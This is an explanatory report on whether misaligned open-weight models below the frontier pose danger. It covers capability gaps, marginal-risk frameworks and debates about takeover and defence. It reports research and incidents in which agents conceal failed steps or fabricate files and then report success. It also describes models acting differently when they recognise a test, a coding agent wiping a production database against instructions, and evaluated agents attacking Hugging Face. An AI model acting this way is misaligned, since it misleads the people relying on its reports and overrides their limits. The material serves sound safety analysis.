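# Are misaligned open models dangerous when stronger AI systems exist?

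## What is a misaligned open model below the frontier?

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight AI model. OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Z.AI in China have all published such models, and companies, universities and private individuals run them on their own machines. Like other AI models, they sometimes act in ways their makers did not intend. AI safety researchers disagree about how much this matters when stronger models exist elsewhere. Following their disagreement requires a few distinctions, chiefly the one between a model that a person misuses and a model that misbehaves without anyone directing it to.

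### Open weights and the frontier

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes a model as open or closed by whether its weights are available. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new data to change its behaviour. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" to "open source" because most such releases leave out the training data and code. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls or licenses. Customers use it through a website or a programming interface, and the developer can monitor the traffic, change the model or withdraw it.

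A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI did not have that option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A developer can replace its own copy of the files with a corrected one, but anyone who has the old copy can keep using it where the developer can't monitor it.

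The frontier is the group of most capable models at a given time, and in 2026 most of them are closed. A model is below the frontier when clearly better ones exist. People usually state the gap in months, and the estimates from 2024 and 2025 that Casper and colleagues cite put the best open models six to twelve months behind. A model can be near the frontier when it is released and far below it a year later with the same weights. Because people keep using old copies, many of the open models in use are further behind than the newest one.

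### Misuse, stripped safeguards and flaws

Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend, without anyone instructing it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways it can arise. The training signal may be a poor measure of what the developer wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. The model may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place and ignored the coin.

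People often also call a model misaligned in cases of misuse or tampering. If a criminal asks an open model for phishing emails and gets good ones, that is misuse, because the model did what its user wanted and the harm comes from the user. In tampering, someone deliberately makes the model harmful, for example by planting a backdoor during training or fine-tuning away its refusals. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models exist in versions that somebody fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. A misaligned model, in the sense used here, does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, even though the developer trained it in good faith and the user gave it an ordinary task.

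A model damaged by fine-tuning can be hard to classify as either misaligned or merely open to misuse. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. If the model only stops refusing harmful requests, harm still depends on a malicious user, but if it begins to act badly on ordinary tasks, it is misaligned, whoever did the fine-tuning.

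### How a flaw gets past testing

Developers test their models before release, and some buyers also test them before using them. A hidden flaw is a misaligned tendency that this testing did not reveal. The simplest reason testing misses a flaw is that the flaw is rare. Suppose an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) hides a failure in one task out of 500. A tester who runs 300 independent tasks has a (1 − 1/500)^300, or about 55%, chance of seeing no case. Even 1,000 runs without a case rule out only rates above roughly 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

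That sum assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, and they may not. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,532 agent tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that adds an inducement to mislead (a threat, a reward, a gap in supervision or a conflicting demand) but leaves the facts the same. A second AI model judged whether the agent had misrepresented what happened, and it agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 100 cases. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model (although Xu and colleagues class all nine of their models as closed), misled in 23.75% of the tool-use tasks in the neutral version and in 80.63% with an inducement. A developer who tested only the neutral version would have underestimated the rate with an inducement by a factor of more than three.

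The choice of test can matter even more. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, ran agents through simulated email, shopping and payment tasks under various kinds of pressure, and found no misleading reports in 472 judged runs of Claude Opus 5, a closed model from Anthropic. In the long, many-step tasks of Xu and colleagues, the same model misled in 58.29% of cases without any inducement. The two teams used different tasks, definitions and judging models, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, a buyer who had read only the first result would have thought the model reliably honest. Scoring can also hide a flaw. When a return label was unreadable, one of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested wrote its own text file, emailed it under the original filename and reported that it had sent the label. It earned a higher completion score than the agent that admitted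 the problem.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect; people score 0.819. The researchers also gave 35 models the same harmful requests in several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, and with 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response. Results on harmless control prompts barely changed from run to run, so noise does not explain the drop.

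The experiment shows that one sentence of context, which an ordinary user would never write, can change a safety score. Compliance also fell, to 12.2%, when the prompt stressed that the situation was real, so the models were not simply behaving better because they were told it was a test. But only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant effect, and the experiment measured obedience to harmful requests, which is a matter of misuse rather than misalignment.

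Testers cannot settle the matter by reading the answers either. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open-weight models differed between test prompts and everyday ones, while at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of it. They also describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often stated that it was being tested. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added statements about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. For open models, then, the well-supported explanations for a missed flaw are that it is rare or that the test conditions were narrow. Test recognition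 may also contribute, but nobody has established how much.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when it tries. Propensity is how often it tries, unprompted, to do something harmful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the two separately among the things that evaluators should assess, and harm from misalignment needs both. A rough formula makes the dependence plain:

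expected harmful outcomes = number of tasks × chance of an attempt per task × chance that an attempt succeeds

If either chance is zero, the product is zero. A model that is very good at hacking does no damage of this kind if it never attempts an unrequested intrusion, and neither does a model that constantly attempts them but always fails.

A model below the frontier is less capable than the strongest models, which lowers the last factor by an amount that depends on the act. A weaker model may lack the skill to break into a well-defended network, but hiding a failed task takes almost no skill, since the agent only has to leave a sentence out of its report.

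Models' propensity to misbehave does not rise or fall consistently with their capability, so being behind the frontier is not evidence that a model behaves better or worse than the leading ones. Zhang and colleagues put models under pressure and found misleading reports in 2.15% of the judged runs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (10 of 466), in 14.19% for Z.AI's GLM 5.3 FlashX and in 14.98% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. Xu and colleagues compared rates of deception with scores on outside capability benchmarks. Under inducement, the more capable models generally misled less in tool-use tasks but slightly more in coding tasks.

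### Three sizes of harm

A local failure, such as a wrong invoice or a deleted folder, hurts the people or organisation running the model, and they can repair it. A large accident affects many people, or a service that many people depend on. It may do great damage, but it ends and people remain in charge afterwards. In a takeover, or any other permanent loss of control, AI systems act outside human direction and people never regain control.

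*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) has a similar scale. "Deviation" covers events that people can contain fairly easily, and "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain only with difficulty. The top level, "strict" loss of control, is narrower because it means an outcome as final as human extinction, while a permanent takeover could leave people alive.

The sizes need separate names because "loss of control" alone can mean any of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies the phrase to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *Playbook* mentions a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, which arguably meets that definition already. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the phrase for systems outside anyone's control with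 no clear path to regaining it, and one wiped database falls far short of that. Tse and colleagues adopt red lines, meaning outcomes they treat as unacceptable, for loss of control as for other dangers. But they leave it off their list of risks that open release amplifies or alters, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes loss of control worse than closed release does. The list does include accidents, such as one flaw in a popular open model spreading to the many products that other firms build on it.

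### A company with a flawed agent

In autumn 2025, the IT staff of a hypothetical distributor of machine parts with about 300 employees downloaded one of the better open-weight models then available. A year later they still run it on the company's own servers, because it is cheap and customer data never leave the building. A harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, makes it an agent. The agent does about 200 tasks a day, matching supplier invoices to orders, filing customs forms and checking each night that the backups ran. In roughly one task out of 500, a step fails and the agent's report omits the failure.

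The company is invented, but the behaviour has precedents. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to send a resignation letter, but the file was empty. It wrote replacement text, attached that, and did not mention the substitution in its final report. Of the nine misleading reports from this model that the judges could classify, five were concealments like this one. Concealment here means that the agent left a material fact it had observed out of a report that read as complete, and implies no motive. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) documents a related pattern across several model families, in which agents whose searches had returned nothing still delivered confident results, sometimes after writing a source document themselves and then analysing it.

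The assumed rate of one task in 500 is about a tenth of the rate Zhang and colleagues measured for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash under pressure. The distributor's staff tried the agent on 300 tasks before relying on it and found no concealed failures. At the assumed rate, that result was slightly more likely than not. The agent now handles 200 tasks a day and conceals about a dozen failures a month, mostly in invoices and customs forms, with a few in the backups.

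## What is the argument that a flaw in a weaker open model matters little?

Many researchers who think that advanced AI could escape human control worry little about open-weight models. They reason that open models trail the best closed ones, so any serious danger will appear in closed models first. By the time an open model is equally capable, people will have stronger systems to hold it in check. On this view, the distributor's flawed agent is a problem for the distributor and perhaps its suppliers, but not a threat to the world.

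Two of the clearest statements of this argument came out of a public dispute over open-weight AI. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict it. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that approached the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic did not sign, although Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. The signatories and their critics argued mainly about competition, China and criminals, but a few writers discussed what happens if an open model itself turns out to be dangerous.

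### Scott Alexander's version

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is one of a loose group of AI safety advocates whom some supporters of open models suspect of wanting to ban them. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he describes himself as neutral. He doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but he would rather wait for that to become clear than use political capital on a ban now.

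In a single paragraph on AI takeover, he concedes that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so the large companies have no solution for hobbyists with open models to spoil. He then supposes that the companies do find one. He writes that the best open model has trailed the closed frontier by about six months for several years and will probably continue to. If closed models are aligned and open ones are dangerous, the closed ones can use those six months to warn people, make preparations and "chart a strategy". He expects the offence-defence balance (how much effort an attacker needs compared with a defender) to favour defenders after that as well.

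Alexander's concession and his supposition together make the strongest sceptical case, which is a dilemma. Either the leading companies learn to align their models, and those models can then protect people from a misaligned open one, or they do not, and the most dangerous misaligned systems are the companies' own. Either way, the open model is not the main danger. But the dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which closed models are reliable enough for everyday business but not for running a defence. And if the companies fail, it follows only that open models add less danger than closed ones, and the danger they add could still be substantial.

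A footnote to the essay gives another reason to think that a downloaded model stays weak. Alexander was among those who objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open, because they expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak and let anyone with a copy become a frontier lab. Since then it has become clear that progress takes enormous amounts of computing power, and people who download a model can, in his words, "use it but not improve upon it". A rogue copy would presumably face the same limit. But "not improve" is too strong. A commenter on an earlier post about open models pointed out that Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, could be turned into a reasoning model in February 2025 by cheap fine-tuning on about a thousand examples, with a method that did not exist when the weights came out.

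### Warning: danger appears first in closed models

One argument is that loss-of-control risks would show up first in closed models, which are more capable than open ones, and that the gap would then give the world time to deal with the same risks in open models. In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), Andrew Dickson describes hearing this in August 2024, during a week at the Constellation Research Center. He talked there to leading researchers on AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it may be misaligned, and asked why nearly all their work concerned models inside frontier labs when powerful open models were spreading outside them. Most were much less worried about open models, and this was the most common reason they gave.

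Dickson calls this position "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem", and his summary of it goes further than the reasoning he heard. He writes that once researchers in the labs see the risks emerge, the labs "will collectively choose to stop, or be forced to stop, releasing open models", so the dangerous open model would never come out. Dickson thinks some version of this is the majority view among researchers and policymakers. He thinks it is wrong, chiefly because he doubts that labs would report what they found or that every developer would stop. Because he is summarizing private conversations with people he disagrees with, the researchers might have put their position more cautiously.

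The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, reached a similar view in July 2026, based on the order in which models are released. He believes that AI may become very dangerous but considers open weights the mildest of its risks. He worries more about theft, since a closed model is only a few terabytes and one person with access could leak it. Open models come out after testing, and after customers have had similarly capable closed models for some time. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier lab while staff are testing a new model. His example is that month's attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's incident report attributes to agents the company was evaluating. That is only one case, but it fits the warning argument.

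In the "labs problem" position, the researchers Dickson met expect the warning to come from a closed model that misbehaves and gets people's attention, whereas Alexander expects it to come from aligned closed models, which would alert people to what a less trustworthy model of the same strength could do. The difference matters because Alexander argues elsewhere in the same essay that a superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready, and that it would be foolish to wait for it to reveal them. If he is right, people cannot count on seeing misbehaviour in time, and the warning has to come from systems they already have reason to trust.

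### Defence: stronger systems defeat the weaker one

Daniel Kokotajlo made the boldest form of the defence argument when he had to explain why AI 2027 says so little about open models. AI 2027, which he co-wrote, is a 2025 scenario in which AI systems become superintelligent within a few years and, in one of its two endings, may wipe out humanity. Dickson complained in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...* (2025) that the scenario mentions open source once, in passing. Dickson argued that if open models trail by a year, the public gets every capability that frightens people inside the labs a year later, and asked how a rogue AI with 2027 capabilities could be "incredibly scary in 2027 and not even worthy of mention in 2028".

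Kokotajlo replied in the comments that his team had thought about this only a little, and added, "I'm not confident." He said a minor lab might release an open equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model in 2028, but by then "an army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. He thought that if terrorists used the open model to build a bioweapon, the superintelligences would probably find and stop them. Even if a group made mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules, which could devastate the biosphere), the superintelligences would know how to stop it or at least keep people safe. He repeated that he was not confident in this and encouraged Dickson to write a counter-scenario.

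The argument depends mostly on the speed of progress. Kokotajlo replied that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, it is so long that it "means irrelevance". If progress accelerates, a lag that stays the same in months becomes a much wider gap in ability. When Dickson asked for research to support this, Kokotajlo answered that it follows from the takeoff speed that AI 2027 describes. He had no survey of opinion to offer and would not have trusted one, because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the topic. He attributed the omission to the team's very limited space. Realistically, he thought, the leading AI would carry out first strikes on any rivals that posed a real threat, but probably none would pose one.

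Kokotajlo's examples are of misuse, with terrorists directing the model, but his reasoning would also apply to a model that acts on its own, because the same surveillance could find a rogue copy. The reasoning does not cover the years before any superintelligence exists, as Dickson argued in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026). He wrote that AI already gives some help with bioweapons, while the army of superintelligences "is nowhere to be found". He also objected that Kokotajlo's defence implies worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which AI 2027 never mentions and few AI leaders would publicly support. He reports that the argument he heard most often in 2024 was that closed models would give the world a warning, but by 2026 it was that the owners of closed models would easily neutralise any threat from open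 ones.

Some versions of the argument don't depend on superintelligence. A control researcher who commented on Dickson's first post thought the world would be better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, had aligned or controlled models, even if others ran misaligned ones without safeguards. The controlled models could defend against attacks and compete with the misaligned ones for resources and in research. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has similarly argued that institutions with more computing power can hold off those with less. The control researcher's claim is only comparative, because a world that is better off with such defenders could still be unsafe.

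*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another reason to worry less about misaligned open models. It argues that they might spread across the internet by themselves but "wouldn't gain much power via this strategy", and that AI systems deployed by influential institutions are a greater concern. However, it also predicts that offence will far outpace defence in the long run, because AI will help to invent new weapons of mass destruction while human bodies stay as vulnerable as they are now. Alexander agrees that rogue open models are not the main takeover threat, but he expects the balance to favour defenders, and his argument partly rests on this.

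### The five premises

The warning and defence arguments are easy to confuse, and Alexander moves from one to the other within two sentences, but either can fail without the other. Warning could work even if attackers always beat defenders, provided that people used the months of warning to keep the dangerous model from being released. Strong enough defenders could cope with a threat that nobody had foreseen. Once people have downloaded a model, a warning can no longer prevent its release, and people can only prepare for it.

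| | Premise | Which argument needs it | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capability gap persists. | Both | How far behind are open models, and does the gap leave time to prepare? |
| 2 | Danger grows with relative capability. | Both | What can a weaker model do once nobody controls it? Does a very large number of copies make up for lower capability? |
| 3 | The stronger systems are trustworthy. | Defence, and Alexander's version of warning | Would defenders with stronger models win? |
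| 4 | Defenders can use the stronger systems. | Defence | Would defenders with stronger models win? |
| 5 | Harm requires winning a contest. | Defence | What if the weaker model already sits inside a critical system? Who would notice and correct a flaw in products built on an open model? |

Kokotajlo can use premise 2 to answer Dickson's puzzle about 2027 and 2028. If danger depends on how a model compares with the systems around it, the same weights become less dangerous each year as those systems improve. The premise is most plausible for harms that resemble a fight, such as an intrusion into a network that a better model is guarding. It is less plausible for harms that depend on absolute ability. A recipe for a pathogen works just as well when a more capable model exists, so Kokotajlo must also assume that the more capable models would contain the outbreak.

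Alexander explicitly states premise 3 as a condition, and the control researcher relaxes it. If people can get useful defensive work out of a model they do not fully trust, by restricting and checking what it does, the stronger systems do not have to be aligned.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook. A strong model may exist without being available to everyone. antirez is sceptical about the danger of open models, but he complains that unequal access to strong models is already a problem in computer security. He says open-source maintainers outside a company's special cyber programme cannot find all the bugs they otherwise could, while people with the right interests get access to frontier cyber models or train open ones further for cyber work.

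Premise 5 holds for a takeover, because a rogue AI would have to acquire money and computers and keep them while people and other AI systems tried to stop it. The premise doesn't apply to accidents, which involve no opponent for stronger systems to defeat.

The defence argument in its full form needs all five premises. As an illustration, if the premises were independent and each were 90% likely, all five would hold with a probability of about 59%. At 80% each, the probability would be about 33%. The premises are related, and the conclusion could survive if one of them partly failed. But someone who finds each premise fairly convincing should still be noticeably less sure of the whole argument. The warning argument adds support, although both arguments depend on the gap and on danger growing with relative capability, so both could fail for the same reason.

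### Marginal risk, step by step

Sceptics often ask a more modest question than who would win: how much risk does an open model add to what exists already? Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to answer it. Marginal risk is the extra risk that open models bring compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues designed the framework for deliberate misuse, and a footnote sets aside AI takeover, which they call speculative. It has six steps, which they illustrate with software that finds security holes automatically:

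1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is individual hackers, small groups or states using such software to find a way in.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already have automated tools, and they need only one hole while defenders have to guard against all of them.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models. Organisations layer their protections, scan their own software and pay outsiders who report bugs.
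4. Look for evidence that open models add risk to this baseline. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for holes with an open model.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better tools and invest in using them, and that better models will not dramatically change the offence-defence balance.

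They concluded that the marginal risk in this case was low at the time. The same steps showed a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, so the method does not automatically favour open release. They also applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Their finding about security holes is now old. Alexander, writing two and a half years later, says that AI systems have become very good at hacking, perhaps superhuman. The finding would fail at the sixth step, because that step contains premise 4 and, in effect, premise 1.

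The framework needs some changes to cover an accidental flaw. In step 1, the threat from the distributor's agent involves no attacker, so the access that the company gave the agent, to invoices, customs forms and backups, matters instead of an attacker's resources. Step 2 compares the agent with clerks who forget things, scripts that fail silently and closed models, which also conceal failures. Zhang and colleagues found misleading reports far more often in the closed GPT-5.6 Sol than in the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so replacing the open agent with a closed one could make things worse. The defences in step 3 are ordinary. Suppliers complain about unpaid invoices, customs officers query forms, and careful companies test whether they can restore their backups.

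In step 4, the evidence does not show that an open model conceals more than a closed one. The added risk is that a flaw is harder to correct, because the distributor would have to hear about a repaired version and install it. However, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that because people customise open models more, these models may behave more differently across products and so be less likely to all fail at once. They did not measure this effect.

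Step 5 looks quite different for an accident than for an attack. A weekly test restore would catch the failed backups, and a second model, not necessarily a stronger one, could compare the agent's reports with the system logs. These defences take little effort, but someone has to decide to use them, and the distributor's staff saw no failures in their 300 trial tasks to prompt that decision. The main difficulty is that a hidden flaw is close to being an "unknown unknown", which Kapoor and colleagues say their framework cannot account for. An analyst can assess concealed failures as a general type but can't name in step 1 the particular flaw that testing missed.

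### Why one framework leaves out loss of control

In 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI published a framework that applies marginal-risk reasoning to open releases. Tse and colleagues left loss of control off its list of risks because they saw no substantial evidence that open release worsens it, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears. They compare open release with closed release, whereas sceptics such as Alexander and Kokotajlo compare an open model with the stronger closed models around it. Someone could therefore accept the framework's scope and reject all five premises of the sceptics' argument.

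Z.AI releases open models itself, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that openness does not worsen the gravest risk. That does not make the finding wrong, and the company has shown some caution, giving vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights because of dual-use risks. A more serious weakness is that evidence against the finding would be hard to collect, because developers cannot monitor the use of weights they have released. A lack of such evidence is therefore weaker support for the finding than it would be for a closed model.

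The framework also bases the amount of testing on relative capability. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the closed frontier. For releases well below it, they consider simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry sufficient. This is a sensible way to spend limited effort if the main worry is dangerous capability, but lighter testing is more likely to miss a rare hidden flaw.

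### A case about takeover, and its silence on accidents

None of these writers claims that open models are harmless. Alexander finds human misuse "more troubling" than takeover by open models, and expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with them before governments react. Antirez thinks an AI disaster could end the human species, but expects it to start somewhere else. Kokotajlo was explaining why open models would not change the course of a world that already contains superintelligences. Even if they are all right about takeover, their arguments have almost no bearing on accidents.

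The distributor's agent shows why. It is not trying to gain anything, and a failure left out of a report nearly always goes unnoticed unless somebody checks. A much better model may be running elsewhere, but nobody has asked it to read the distributor's logs. If a disk fails the day after the agent conceals a failed backup, the company loses a day's records, however strong the best closed model is.

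## How far behind are open models, and does the gap leave time to prepare?

Both the warning argument and the defence argument depend on open models staying behind the best closed ones. On nearly every broad measure, open models did stay behind throughout 2026. Most estimates put the best open-weight model between three and seven months behind, depending on which skill researchers tested and how they measured the gap. The year also provided a fairly direct test of whether a few months is enough time to prepare, because two closed models became much better at hacking in April and open models then began to catch up.

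### The overall gap

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the gap at around three months and seven points.

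Epoch's researchers measured the gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and published the average. For each day, they took the highest-scoring open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The day's gap is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

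This rule favors open models. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is above the 150.0 of GPT-5, the August model, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so under the 5% rule it could well count as level with Gemini 3 Pro. If Epoch had required a strictly higher score, the average gap would have been six months. Someone preparing for a danger should probably plan with the shorter gap, since an open model may already have the ability by then.

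Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and the leading closed labs do not always release their best models. An unreleased model adds to the lead, but people outside the company get no warning from it unless the company talks about it.

The gap between open and closed models can look quite different in months than in points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June 2026 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, scored 51, which matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. The lead in points matters more for the defence argument because it shows how much stronger the defenders' model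 is, while the warning argument depends on the lead in months.

The newest estimate of the time lag is from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models already had. He found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

### The gap in hacking

Governments have tested hacking more closely than any other skill. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of how far open models trail in hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways.

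The narrow tests were 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, at four levels of difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

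The longer tests were simulated company networks, which a model had to attack from start to finish without help. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model even when it came out, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models on this test. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

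AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did little to get the best performance out of them. It also warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the April jump by two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Later tests disagree about how far behind open models are. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), though The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2. Z.ai then published GLM-5.3, which Anthropic tested on a benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that it built complete, working attacks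 in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview had built 56. Anthropic sells closed models and has warned about open ones, so it has some interest in a finding that open models are catching up fast.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a broader mix of hacking tests. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so it matched the closed frontier of about February, before the April jump. It had therefore nearly matched the spring's leading model on one test of writing attacks, but apparently not on hacking as a whole.

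### What an average hides

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that a single number for the gap hides which capabilities the models have. If an open model is eight months behind in three skills and level in the fourth, its average lag is six months. People who rely on that average will overestimate the lag in the fourth skill by six months, and that skill may be the dangerous one.

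A government assessment found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was less far behind in hacking than overall. Its overall capabilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, while its hacking resembled that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier (CAISI, 2026). The full CAISI report still rates it significantly less capable in hacking than the strongest closed US models.

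The gap also varies within hacking. Z.ai's own figures, reproduced in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of two leading closed models at finding flaws (84.5 against 83.8 and 83.6) but well behind them at exploiting flaws. The benchmark for finding flaws gives the model a description of a known flaw and asks it to trigger the fault, so a high score does not show that it can discover new ones. In their own tests, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found the older GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

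Outside security, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark in November, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. In late 2026 the gap therefore ranged from nothing to at least seven months, depending on the skill. A flawed model's danger depends on the gap in the skill the harm requires, and concealing a failed backup requires almost no skill.

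### A fixed gap and a fixed threshold

Researchers often measure an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of skilled human work. Suppose this length doubles every four months, the best closed model can now complete 16-hour tasks, and open models trail by either four or seven months.

| Months from now | Closed frontier | Open, 4 months behind | Open, 7 months behind |
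|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 4 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 19 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 64 hours | 38 hours |

If the length of tasks that frontier models can handle doubles every four months, an open model four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the frontier model can. An open model seven months behind can handle tasks about 30% as long (2^(−7/4)). These ratios stay constant as both models improve, which is why the gap looks reassuring to anyone who imagines a contest between the two.

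But the open model's own ability rises eightfold in a year. Suppose some harmful act becomes possible once an agent can do 40 hours of work without help. The closed frontier reaches that level after 5.3 months, and open models reach it four or seven months later, after 9.3 or 12.3 months. If the danger depends on a fixed level of ability, the gap only delays it. This is the weak point of premise 2, that danger grows with relative capability.

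Faster progress, which Kokotajlo relies on, would give defenders with the best models a much larger advantage but no more time to prepare. If task length doubled every month, an open model four months behind could complete tasks only a sixteenth as long as the frontier model could. It would still reach 40-hour tasks four months after the closed model.

The example mixes scales, because Epoch and AISI did not measure their gaps in task length. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) did, by fitting curves to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. It found that open models lagged by about 4.4 months and that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long, which is close to the factor of two in the example. In Mozilla's fit, task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued,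 open models would catch up in about eleven months, but there are reasons to doubt that they will.

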